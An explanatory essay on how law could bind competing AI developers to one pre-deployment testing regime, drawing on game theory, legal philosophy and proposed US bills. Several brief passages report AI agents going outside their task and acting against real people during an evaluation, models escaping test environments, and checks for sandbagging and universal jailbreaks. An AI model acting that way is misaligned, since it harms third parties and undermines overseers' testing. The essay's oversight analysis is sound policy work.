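# Legal mechanisms for making one shared safety-testing regime binding on competing AI developers

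## Why competing developers may need one testing regime

Pre-deployment testing means checking an AI model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its developer releases it or puts it to wide internal use. A testing regime is the set of rules for those checks, covering what the testers look for, who they are, when they test, what counts as a pass, and what happens after a failure. In the United States, the companies that build the most capable models test them mostly under voluntary agreements with the government and policies they wrote themselves, though a few state laws also apply. More than one regime would be sound, and the candidates differ a good deal. Thorough testing takes time and money, so each company gains by testing less than its rivals. The legal problem is how to choose one regime and make it binding on companies that have this incentive.

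### What testers do, and to whom

Testers often begin by measuring what a model can do without safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and they want to find out what someone could obtain by stealing the model or getting around its refusals. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. The government had not disclosed which benchmarks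 (standard sets of scored tasks) it would use.

Other tests target a model's safeguards. At the UK's AI Security Institute, specialists attack a model in search of a "universal jailbreak", a general way around its safety rules. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, finding one took several hours, up from minutes for the previous generation of models. Every system the Institute tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

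Testers also look for sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Anthropic checked for it during a 24-hour review of its Claude Mythos Preview model before letting its own staff use the model, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Checking models before internal use matters more than it once did because, as the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development.

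Only a few companies are involved. Six signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments, in September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. (Some later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.) Four of the six also have testing agreements with CAISI: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (through Google DeepMind) and xAI. Microsoft has a testing agreement too, but is not one of the six signatories. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have neither signed the accord nor made a testing agreement with CAISI.

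Definitions of frontier AI differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. Statutes use thresholds for computing power, revenue or spending, and moving a threshold can greatly change how many models a law covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites May 2026 estimates that three models were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and about fifteen more with between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would therefore increase the number of models covered from three to about eighteen.

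### Two regimes a regulator could defend

Suppose a regulator has to choose between two regimes. Both are inventions for the sake of argument, though each borrows from something real.

Under regime A, government staff do the testing. Thirty days before release, the developer gives them its model both with and without safeguards. The testers run a fixed set of tasks in cyberattack, biology and chemistry, and each subject has a numerical threshold. The developer may release the model if it stays below every threshold without safeguards, or if its safeguards withstand a set number of hours of attack by experts. CAISI's work is the closest existing example, but its agreements are voluntary and the government has not announced a pass mark.

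Under regime B, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. An accredited outside tester with access to the model's internals, the training records and the staff decides whether the argument holds. The developer chooses its evidence rather than running tests fixed in advance, but the tester can demand more, and the developer can't release the system until the tester is satisfied. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of tall buildings have since adopted them too. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already provide for them in their safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and limit severe risks.

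The main advantage of regime A is that every developer faces the same tests, run by someone it does not pay. The UK institute could report that protection varies across companies because it had attacked several companies' products. Government testers can also use classified knowledge of weapons that a private firm may never see.

But a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as models improve. Frontier models increasingly score near the top of the older general-knowledge benchmarks, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and once every model does, a benchmark can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Regime A also tests a single model at a single point in time. Brundage and colleagues describe how a verdict on one model can be correct and still mislead. The developer may run a riskier version in-house that nobody examined, or connect the model to a new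 tool a week after the test. Someone may steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it without the safeguards that allowed it to pass.

Another weakness of Regime A is that it depends on a single tester. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well outside their task and acted against real people. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and could resume most of its work only around the start of October. If British law had required a pass from those evaluations, developers would have had to wait or release without one.

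Regime B covers much of what regime A misses, because the tester examines the company as well as the model. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and the bird-strike test is one step in a longer argument for its safety. A good safety case for an AI model would likewise cover training choices, internal versions and the company's plans for after release.

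A bad safety case is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision someone has already made. Feakins and colleagues think that current safety cases for frontier AI run this risk. In most of them, the developer argues for safety only at the point of release, and the argument is essentially that it looked for problems and found none. One safety case gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim.

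An auditor's independence may also depend on who pays it. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors drew much of their income from a few large clients. An auditor of frontier AI would have only a few large clients. Brundage and colleagues also expect that the two levels of audit now feasible would catch mistakes but would probably miss deliberate deception.

### Why evidence may not settle the choice

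Research may not show which regime is better any time soon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current testing methods as unreliable for measuring both what models can do and how they tend to behave, and adds that no pre-deployment test can anticipate every failure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proves that test scores alone cannot identify how far a model's behaviour under test departs from its behaviour in use. This is a problem for both regimes, because Regime A's thresholds are test scores and a safety case relies on test scores for much of its evidence.

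No country has run either regime, in the form described here, on frontier models for long enough to compare results. The disasters that both regimes aim to prevent are rare, so several years without one under either regime would be only weak evidence in its favour. A regulator could reasonably choose A if it worries most about help with weapons, or B if it worries most about what happens inside the companies.

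A regime could also mix the two approaches. Brundage and colleagues themselves favour private auditors under public supervision, and a regulator could keep government tests for weapons-related capabilities and leave the rest to a safety case. A mixture might well be better than either pure regime, but many mixtures are possible and somebody still has to choose one. Some would also weaken the methods they combine. For example, Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into hard standards, since the point of a safety case is that its argument can be tailored to the system.

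### What is lost when developers follow different regimes

If one developer passes regime A and its rival passes regime B, a hospital choosing between their models learns that one stayed below certain scores and the other persuaded an auditor, but not which is safer. An insurer or a minister has the same problem. Brundage and colleagues argue that without shared assessment, risks that run through the whole industry are hard to detect until something fails. They add that a careless company can make much the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, so the careful company gains little commercially from its extra work.

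When testing regimes differ, companies can also choose the easier test. Most outside evaluations now take place under confidential contracts that each developer negotiates itself, and developers have considerable influence over timing, scope and publication. The secrecy makes it hard to know how often a company picks a tester because it expects a favorable result. Companies' disclosures are uneven enough to allow such choices. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

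Separate testing regimes also duplicate work. A company that sells in several places has to satisfy each place's rules, which already differ on whether outside evaluation is compulsory, which risks count and how fast a developer must report an incident. Testers repeat work too, since each regime needs its own tasks and secure facilities.

But if every developer takes the same test, whatever it misses goes undetected at all of them, and a pause like the UK institute's would stop everyone at once. For similar reasons, CSIS values the American states as places to try out different rules. The case for one regime therefore depends on judging that the losses from mismatch outweigh the benefits of experiment, and that judgement could change as testing improves.

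### The choice as a coordination problem

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party does better by fitting its choice to the others' choices, and more than one combination of choices would work. The philosopher David Lewis, who built a theory of convention on such cases, used an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio. When a telephone call was cut off, one person had to ring back while the other waited. If both rang, both got the engaged tone, and if both waited, the call did not resume. Either person could ring back, and Oberlin's custom was that the original caller did.

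People often reach the same answer through salience, the quality that makes one option stand out, so that each party expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Station. Many other places would work just as well, but people expect others to think of the booth.

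Unlike the players in Schelling's puzzle, the developers have favourites. In a two-firm example, Firm 1 prefers A because it already works closely with government testers, while Firm 2 prefers B because it has invested in safety cases. Both would rather use the same regime than different ones. The table gives the value of each outcome to each firm, with Firm 1's value first.

| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
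|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both use A, neither gains by switching alone, because the switcher's payoff would drop to 0. The same is true if both use B. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium. This game has two, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which each firm chooses at random. Let *q* be the probability that Firm 2 uses A. Firm 1 then expects 3*q* from using A and 2(1 − *q*) from using B. It will choose at random only if these are equal, so *q* = 2/5. The same calculation for Firm 2 shows that Firm 1 must use A with probability 3/5. Each firm therefore chooses its own favourite 60% of the time. Both choose A with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25, and both choose B with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25, so they match 48% of the time. Each firm's expected payoff is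 (6/25 × 3) + (6/25 × 2) = 1.2.

If a legislature imposes regime A on both firms, Firm 2 gets 2 for certain, instead of the 1.2 it could expect with no decision. Firm 2 is therefore better off even though the legislature rejected the regime it preferred.

The randomness represents each firm's uncertainty about what the other will do, since companies do not actually choose at random. The zeros are also unrealistically low, because a developer that tests under its own preferred regime gains something even when nobody follows. But the result does not depend on the zeros. If a mismatch is instead worth *d* to each firm, the same calculation gives each an expected payoff of (6 − *d*²)/(5 − 2*d*), which is less than 2 whenever *d* is less than 2. With *d* at 1, for example, each expects about 1.67.

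This result depends on *d* staying below 2. If a mismatch is worth 2.2 to each firm, each does best by choosing its favourite whatever the other does, and a law imposing A would leave Firm 2 worse off. The law would still raise the firms' combined total from 4.4 to 5, but Firm 2 would have good reason to oppose it. Real developers may be closer to this case than the simple model suggests, because much of the harm from test results that can't be compared falls on customers and the public, and developers bear only part of it.

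In late 2026, salience alone does not solve the problem, because developers have two obvious options. The CAISI agreements point towards government testing. The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, which points towards something more like regime B. That pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A statute could lead developers to settle on one option simply because every developer knows that every other developer has read it. Whether the statute also gives them a duty to follow its choice is a separate question.

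### Choosing a regime and stopping free-riding

Even if the legislature picks regime A and both firms adopt it, either firm may still skimp on compliance. It could train its model on tasks close to the official ones, or send the testers a safer version than the one it plans to sell. Under regime B, it could write a thin safety case and look for a lenient auditor. In each case the firm free-rides, benefiting from the public trust that its rival's compliance earns while avoiding the expense of complying itself.

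Skimping and mismatch need different remedies. Once a country settles on driving on the right, drivers keep to that side for their own safety, with little policing. Speed limits need more enforcement, because a driver in a hurry gains by speeding even when everyone else observes the limit. Similarly, a clear and credible announcement may be enough to bring developers to one regime, provided that a mismatch leaves them worse off than adopting the regime they like less. Getting them to test honestly under that regime takes inspection and a penalty large enough to outweigh what they save by skimping.

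A law can accomplish one of these tasks and fail at the other. If it imposed heavy fines for "inadequate testing" but named no regime, it would push each firm to test hard by its own standard, and the results would be as hard to compare as before. A law that named regime A but provided for no inspection would give every firm the same test and let each decide how honestly to take it. Choosing the regime probably has to come first, since an inspector needs a common standard to show that a company has fallen short.

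## When enacting a standard creates a duty to follow it

Once a legislature enacts regime A, under which government staff run fixed tests, any developer covered by the statute has a legal duty not to release a model without those tests. It is harder to say whether the developer also has a reason to comply apart from the penalty. Inspectors see only part of what a company does, so a developer that recognises no such reason is likely to skimp on whatever they can't see.

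Legal philosophers have argued for decades about whether people have a moral duty to obey the law as well as a legal one. Joseph Raz (1985) argues in *The Obligation to Obey* that the legal duty is just the duty to do each thing the law requires, such as paying tax and keeping contracts.

Aristotle distinguished rules that have the same force everywhere from rules on matters that are indifferent until somebody settles them, such as the price of a prisoner's ransom. Giudice's *The Normativity of Law* explains how Thomas Aquinas developed the idea. Lawmakers can deduce a law against killing from the principle that one should do no harm, but they can't deduce which side of the road people should drive on, so they have to choose one. Aquinas called this kind of choice *determinatio*.

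A duty not to release a model that would help someone make a nerve agent resembles the law against killing. A requirement to hand the model over thirty days before release is more like Aristotle's example of a law setting a prisoner's ransom, since twenty-five days might work equally well. The choice between regime A and regime B, in which an outside tester judges the developer's own safety case, falls somewhere in between, because both are defensible but they detect different dangers and suit different companies.

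### Finnis and the farmer

John Finnis (1985), in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory*, argues that enacting a law changes what people ought to do, even people who think the law unwise. He was answering Raz's 1979 book *The Authority of Law*, which used the example of a river that stays clean only if enough people refrain from polluting it. Raz agreed that each person has a moral reason to do their share, and that law helps by publicly announcing what the scheme is and what each person has to do. But in his view the moral reason comes from people's cooperation, whether a statute, a campaign by enthusiasts or spontaneous habit brought it about.

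Finnis imagines a farmer or manufacturer on the riverbank who thinks the anti-pollution policy is a mistake. Other ways of disposing of waste cost money, and the country's exporters compete with foreign firms that face no such rules. Finnis argues that a statute gives this man sufficient reason to stop polluting, while a propaganda campaign or his neighbours' example does not. The farmer relies on the law to protect his land, to make buyers pay him and to support the price of his crops. He thinks that votes of elected representatives are a fair way to settle national questions, and he expects the losers to comply when his side wins, so in fairness he should comply when his side loses.

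The argument depends on taking the law as a whole. Finnis calls the law a "seamless web", meaning that its subjects may not pick and choose among its rules. The farmer may gain nothing from the pollution law, but he gains a great deal from the legal system it belongs to, and the people who imposed this burden on him bear burdens under other laws.

Finnis also argues that a group can coordinate its action only by unanimity or by authority. The people by the river could keep it pure, let everyone use it as a sewer, charge for dumping, or allow limited dumping under inspection. If a quarter of the population favours each scheme and acts accordingly, no scheme gets enough compliance to deliver significant benefits. Since these people won't agree on which scheme is best, they have to agree to follow whichever one a recognised procedure selects. He thinks law is well suited to this task because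 it can produce clear answers quickly, its rules are stable and general, and its officials can hold free-riders to the scheme by procedures that limit bias.

Like the farmer, a developer might complain that regime A's tests are costly and that some foreign rivals will never take them. Finnis could answer that the same developer expects the courts to enforce its contracts and the police to pursue anyone who steals its model weights.

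### Whether this is really a coordination problem

Finnis had already linked legal authority to coordination in his 1980 book *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, and critics, including Leslie Green in *Law, Co-ordination, and the Common Good* (1983), criticized him for misapplying an idea from game theory. In game theory, nobody in a coordination problem gains by departing from the solution the others adopt, so nobody needs a duty to keep to it. River pollution is different because the farmer may save money by secretly dumping his waste, no matter how many of his neighbours comply.

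Finnis accepted this account of the game but denied relying on it, though he admitted that he should have drawn the distinction much more explicitly. He uses "coordination problem" for any situation in which many people could gain something important by acting together, they share enough interest to make some joint scheme attractive, and the difficulty is selecting a scheme in a way that gets people to follow it. He thinks the game theorist's version is too simple because it assumes that every player ranks the outcomes completely and consistently, and that all of them prefer the obvious solution to none. In the river example, many people would rather have no scheme than the one the law selects.

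Either kind of problem could arise among AI developers. In the two-firm example, Firm 2 gains from a shared regime A when a mismatch is worth nothing, but loses from it when a mismatch is worth 2.2. A game theorist wouldn't call the second case a coordination problem, but Finnis could, because a shared regime would raise the firms' combined payoff and benefit the public.

His reply meets the objection but makes his case harder, because a firm that would do better without a common regime has no self-interested reason to comply. The argument from fairness then has to succeed on its own.

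### Raz's reply

*Coercion and the Prima Facie Duty to Obey the Law* (Crowe, 2019) explains Raz's view that an authority should help people act on the reasons they already have, by sparing them the work of weighing everything up each time. If it does this, its instruction is both a reason to comply and what Raz calls an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. A developer that accepted a government threshold in this way would not reconsider before every release whether the threshold was too strict. Raz agrees that officials present all law as having this kind of authority, but he denies that all of it does.

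Raz gives three examples of laws that do create a duty. A worker whose tools could injure passers-by should follow safety regulations because the government experts who issued them know more about the danger. A visitor to a beauty spot that is being ruined by barbecues would achieve nothing by abstaining alone, but should abstain once a new law makes it likely that others will too. An opponent of nuclear power should not illegally block the road to a construction site, because doing so might encourage others to take the law into their own hands and so weaken a reasonably just government.

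The reasons in these examples do not apply to every person or every breach. Raz says that the law on pharmaceutical safety has no authority over a citizen who is the greatest living expert on pharmaceuticals. A breach that nobody ever discovers generally does not weaken the government.

Some laws add nothing to people's moral duties. A decent person refrains from murder because it is wrong, and Raz would feel insulted by the suggestion that he refrained out of respect for the statute. The same is true of part of any testing law, since a developer that recklessly releases a dangerous model acts wrongly whatever its rivals do, and even if no legislature has considered the matter. The law adds to this duty by settling how developers must check their models for danger.

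Raz thinks it is circular to argue that people must obey every law because the law is a seamless web. Officials may present the law as all or nothing, but people have to treat it that way only if they already have a duty to obey all of it. He also doubts the argument from fairness, because people often receive the law's benefits without asking for them or having any choice, and many breaches harm nobody. And because lawmakers make mistakes, a general duty to obey might lead people to mistreat pensioners as well as to keep the river clean.

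In Raz's best argument against Finnis, ten years have passed since the river law, and people either generally follow the scheme or have forgotten it. If they have forgotten it, one farmer's compliance achieves nothing, except perhaps to avoid a penalty or a misunderstanding. If they follow it, he has good reason to join in. Raz concludes that the reason to comply is the practice, since the statute is the same in both cases.

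This is a serious problem for a general duty to obey, but a much smaller one for Finnis's account of the moment of choice. Raz accepts that law can make a moral difference when coordination is desirable and doesn't yet exist. Frontier AI testing is still at that stage, so Finnis and Raz are closer on this topic than their conclusions suggest. Gavison had already argued in *Natural Law, Positivism, and the Limits of Jurisprudence*, a 1982 review of books by both men, that they reach similar conclusions about obedience in different terms.

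Duke (2013) argues that Finnis is vulnerable to these objections because he treats the common good mainly as a means to the good of individuals, and that he could make a stronger case by treating it as part of each person's own good. That premise is more contentious, and it would be odd to apply it to a company.

### Crowe's two conditions

Jonathan Crowe, a law professor at Bond University in Australia, agrees with Raz that law has no general authority, but tries to defend part of the ordinary belief that it does. He argues that everyone has a pro tanto reason, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, to pursue the common good, which he defines as everyone in the community having enough good options to live a fulfilling life. This takes cooperation, so people also have a pro tanto reason to follow the norms through which their community cooperates.

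Crowe holds that people have a duty to follow a norm only if it is reasonable and salient enough that they can expect others to follow it. Legal status doesn't guarantee either condition, but it is some evidence of both where the legal system is at least minimally effective and minimally just, because people there tend to follow the law and many of its rules will be sensible.

Crowe concludes that people in such a system have a weak prima facie duty to obey. He means that they have a presumptive reason to believe that they have decisive reason to obey, whereas many philosophers use the phrase for a duty that holds unless something outweighs it. On his account, someone who learns that the law requires an act should start by assuming that they ought to do it, and should drop the assumption if the facts go against it.

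Suppose a road has a posted legal limit of 50 km/h, but almost everyone drives at 70. If nothing else makes 70 dangerous, a driver is probably better off doing the same, since matching the speed of other traffic is generally safer. The legal limit isn't salient as the speed to coordinate on, so it doesn't bind.

Crowe finds the same idea in David Lewis's work on convention. American drivers who stay on the right avoid trouble with the highway patrol, but Lewis remarked that if he expected everyone else to drive on the left, he would too, regardless of the patrol. Crowe adds that people follow custom over law only when they gain enough by matching one another.

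A local government might put a traffic light where it slows everyone down and makes nobody safer. Crowe argues that drivers should still stop when it is red, because other people expect them to and predictable traffic rules matter more than the delay. For the same reason, a developer whose rivals are following regime A can't justify ignoring it just by showing that it is somewhat worse than regime B. A's flaws would have to be bad enough to outweigh the value of a common regime.

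Penalties strengthen the duty. They give people reason to expect that others will comply, which makes the norm more salient. They also give each person more reasons to comply, both for her own sake and for the sake of others, since someone in prison can't support her family or help her colleagues with their work.

Crowe regards this as a moral hazard for governments. A heavy enough penalty can make an inefficient or unjust rule salient and drive out a better practice. It can also make obedience the right choice, so conscientious people follow a rule that ought not to exist and become complicit in its harm. He thinks legal authorities should use penalties sparingly, because law can generally coordinate people fairly well without them.

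One might object that a robber's threat also gives the victim a reason to hand over the money, but not a duty to do so. Crowe could reply that a public penalty changes what people expect each other to do, and that these expectations matter morally when people need to coordinate. That seems right about salience, but it does little to show that the wish to avoid punishment creates a duty.

### How a law can work without penalties

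In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, Richard McAdams (2000) argues that law can coordinate people without penalties by changing what they expect each other to do. He is concerned with behaviour and says little about moral duty. If drivers had no custom about which side of the road to use, a government could solve the problem by announcing "Drive on the right", with no penalty attached. Each driver would expect the others to follow the announcement, and would drive on the right to avoid a crash.

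Whoever makes the announcement needs no special authority. When a bystander starts directing traffic at a jammed junction, drivers follow his signals even though nobody appointed him. A driver told to wait would rather go first, but he waits because he can see that the other driver has been waved on and is likely to move.

McAdams reports an experiment in which pairs of players tried to choose the same one of three options, with no reason to prefer any of them. They succeeded 40% of the time without help and 98% of the time after the experimenters recommended an option. In another game from the same research, players could divide the payoff 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 3 and 7, so their interests conflicted. When the experimenters recommended the same unequal split for all six rounds, more than half the players ignored it and stuck with the equal split. When the recommendation alternated, giving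 each side the larger share three times, all the players eventually followed it. A legislature might likewise get more cooperation if its choices don't always suit the same company. For example, it could adopt government tests for weapons capabilities, which one company might prefer, and safety cases for internal use, which another might.

McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, used a game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to give way. Messages that highlighted one outcome tended to produce it, even when the players could see that a random mechanical process had picked the message. A message picked by another participant worked significantly better than a random one only if that participant had earned the role on merit. If this holds outside the laboratory, developers may be somewhat more likely to follow a standard from a body they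 regard as expert.

That condition is far from certain. McAdams concedes that the experiments he reviews don't deal specifically with law, and according to *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, the effect is exceedingly difficult to test in the field. McAdams also says that societies still need penalties, because some people will always gain by breaking a convention.

An existing custom is a further obstacle. McAdams thinks that if everyone already drove on the right, an unenforced proclamation to drive on the left would probably change nothing. People stick to a custom because past behaviour is their best guide to what others will do next. But a new law can sometimes compete with past behaviour as a guide. Where people have always tolerated smoking, a "no smoking" sign may make smokers wonder whether the people around them will still put up with it.

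### A statute that departs from industry practice

If every frontier developer already follows regime B when the legislature enacts regime A, the situation resembles Thomas Street, except that a developer can take the government's tests and also prepare a safety case for its outside tester, while nobody can drive at 50 and 70 at once. Doing both costs more and may delay a release, but taking the government's tests doesn't endanger anyone in the way that driving slowly among faster cars can. The best argument for breaking the speed limit therefore mostly doesn't apply to developers.

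Finnis would have the developer follow regime A because the law requires it. Even if the developer believes that B is better, and is right, he would have it comply while campaigning to change the law. In his river example, however, no scheme had been settled, whereas these developers have already agreed unanimously on B, and unanimity is the only alternative to authority that he allows. He could reply that they agreed only among themselves, without asking the hospitals, insurers and voters who also have a stake in how companies test AI models. His argument would be weaker if officials didn't enforce the statute, because he values law partly for imposing the chosen scheme on free-riders.

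On Raz's view, the developer should consider each part of regime A separately. Government testers with classified knowledge of weapons probably know more than the company about what would help a weapons programme, so the company should defer to them on that. It may have less reason to defer on the behaviour of its own internal systems, where it is more like the expert on pharmaceuticals. Whether it should help make A the common regime depends, as in the barbecue example, on whether the statute is likely to get the other developers to adopt A. If everyone still uses B ten years later and officials have forgotten A, the statute no longer gives the company a reason to follow A. Until then, the company has another reason to comply if it is famous, because openly defying a safety law may encourage others to do the same.

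On Crowe's account, the first question is whether regime A is salient. If all the developers use B and expect to keep using it, A is not salient and the presumption in its favour fails. A developer may then keep to B, provided that B is a reasonable way to protect the public. The Thomas Street example meets this condition by assuming that 70 is a safe speed, but an industry can settle on a practice because it is cheap. If regime B has come to involve thin safety cases and lenient auditors, its popularity among developers is not a reason to follow it.

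Under McAdams's theory, the statute alone would probably leave regime B in place, though a well-publicised starting date might make each developer wonder what the others will do. In the two-firm example, where a mismatch is worth nothing, each firm's choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the other moving to A. By the same calculation as before, Firm 1 should switch if *p* is more than 2/5, while Firm 2, which prefers B, needs *p* to be more than 3/5.

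With a penalty of 1 unit for staying with B, Firm 1 should switch when *p* is above 1/5, and Firm 2 when it is above 2/5. Each firm also knows that the other now needs less convincing, so it has more reason to expect a switch. This is the effect on salience that Crowe describes. Yet if each firm is certain that the other will stay, both stay with B and pay the penalty, much as Lewis would have driven on the left despite the patrol.

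With a larger penalty, both firms move to regime A. Under Crowe's theory, each then has a duty to follow A, even if B was the better regime and only the penalty made them switch. Anyone proposing heavy penalties for departing from a single standard therefore needs some confidence in that standard, or a quick way to correct it.

While it is unclear which regime will prevail, a developer with enough time and money would do best to take the government's tests and maintain its safety case. Doing both satisfies Finnis, and neither Raz nor Crowe gives the developer much reason to refuse. The theories conflict in practice only when a developer lacks the time or money to do both properly.

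### From citizens to companies

These theories are mainly about individuals, and some parts of them apply to companies better than others. The argument from fairness is probably stronger for companies. Raz objects that citizens often have no choice about the benefits they receive, but a company's founders asked the state to create it, usually with limited liability for its owners. He also accepts that consent to the law of a reasonably just government creates a duty to obey, but says too few people have consented. Registering a company is hardly consent to every later statute, though it is a more deliberate step toward consent than most citizens take.

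Other parts of these theories are harder to apply to companies. Finnis appeals to fairness and friendship as elements of human flourishing. Raz thinks that people who identify with their community can acquire a duty of loyalty that includes obeying its laws. A company can't flourish or identify with a community, although its directors and staff may, so any duty of this kind has to fall on the people who make its decisions. Some of Crowe's reasons for avoiding punishment are also weaker for a corporate fine, because nobody goes to prison and no family loses a parent, although a large enough fine may still harm employees and customers.

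The exemption for experts matters more for companies than for citizens. Few citizens know more than the regulator about the safety of medicines, but a frontier developer often knows more than anyone else about its own model. It also profits from deciding that the model is ready. Raz grants that temptation and bias distort judgement, and that in some areas caution requires people to submit to authority. Deciding whether one's own product needs further tests is plausibly one of those areas, so a company should hesitate to claim the exemption.

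In earlier work, Gavison also argues that public standards are useful partly because people can't excuse themselves from following them by disputing whether they are justified. This is especially valuable when the company holds most of the evidence needed to settle that dispute.

The focal-point theory needs the least adjustment to apply to AI developers. Frontier developers all know that their rivals read new statutes, so a clear rule should shape their expectations at least as well as it shapes drivers'. But the theory covers only choices that rivals can observe. A developer that publicly adopts regime A can still train its model on tasks close to the official tests, and shared expectations won't prevent this if rivals can't detect it.

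## The case for a government standard enforced before release

A developer can't watch its rivals run their tests, but it can see when they release a model, which is a good reason for the law to control release. If a public body wrote the standard and someone outside the company had to check each model against it before release, a company that skimped on testing would risk its own launch, and its rivals wouldn't have to take its word for how carefully it tested.

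### One standard for every developer

In September 2026 twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate asking for a law under which the government would set binding safety standards. They also wanted independent evaluators to examine models before companies deployed them, publicly or in-house. They argued that when transparency is voluntary, companies decide how much to disclose.

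A company that sets its own pass mark can choose one that its next model will meet. A more careful company can choose a stricter one, but it loses time to its rivals. Suppose thorough testing takes thirty days. If only one of two rivals does it, the other gains a month's lead. If the law makes both wait, neither gains on the other, and the only remaining drawback is the delay itself. A foreign developer outside the law's reach can still gain a lead by not waiting.

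For the same reason, a promise by the willing companies isn't enough. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, California senator Adam Schiff (2026) welcomed the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, but argued that Congress had to require all of them to accept monitors.

The best argument for a government pass mark may be that choosing one is only partly a technical matter. Testers can estimate how much a model would help someone trying to make a nerve agent, but testing can't settle how much help is too much, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in return for a useful product. The public bears most of that risk, while the company earns most of its return by releasing the model. An agency that answers to elected officials therefore has a better claim to set the limit than the company does, even if the company knows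 the model better.

Some developers accept much of this. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a regime, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that would let the government block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and giving the government power to block risky training. It also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

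### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the September letter asked for. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November 2026. They published draft text on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It is still a discussion draft, so the sponsors are inviting comments and have not formally introduced it.

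The draft would require the frontier AI companies it covers to meet safety standards set by the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators stationed inside the companies would test each model before the company deployed it, whether to customers or to its own staff. If a model seemed unacceptably dangerous, the Secretary of Commerce could block its release.

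Testing before internal deployment closes a large gap. If the law applied only to public release, a company could use a dangerous model in-house for months, to write code or help train its successor, without any official having seen it. Evaluators working inside the company could also examine versions it never plans to sell, which regime A would miss because it tests only once, thirty days before release. The SAFE AI Act therefore keeps regime A's government testers but gives them some of the access that regime B gives its auditor.

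The draft also covers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better AI systems. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

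Congress would require by statute that every covered model take a government test before internal use as well as public release. Officials would decide what the test contains, what score is good enough, how fast capabilities may grow and how much human oversight is meaningful. Two Secretaries of Commerce could also disagree, on the same evidence, about whether a model is "unacceptably dangerous".

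The Act has to leave officials some discretion, because a set of test tasks written into a statute in 2027 would probably be useless by 2029. But although the Act would establish who chooses the testing regime, developers would have nothing specific to converge on until officials published their standard.

Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives the sponsors' case. Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself, and that AI companies currently write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy argues more mildly that companies should be able to show they have done the necessary work before their systems are widely used, and that an outsider should check it. The sponsors also promise civil penalties and would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

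### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on 3 December 2026, the day after the House sponsors released their draft. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and see it as a way to write the Trump administration's current approach into law.

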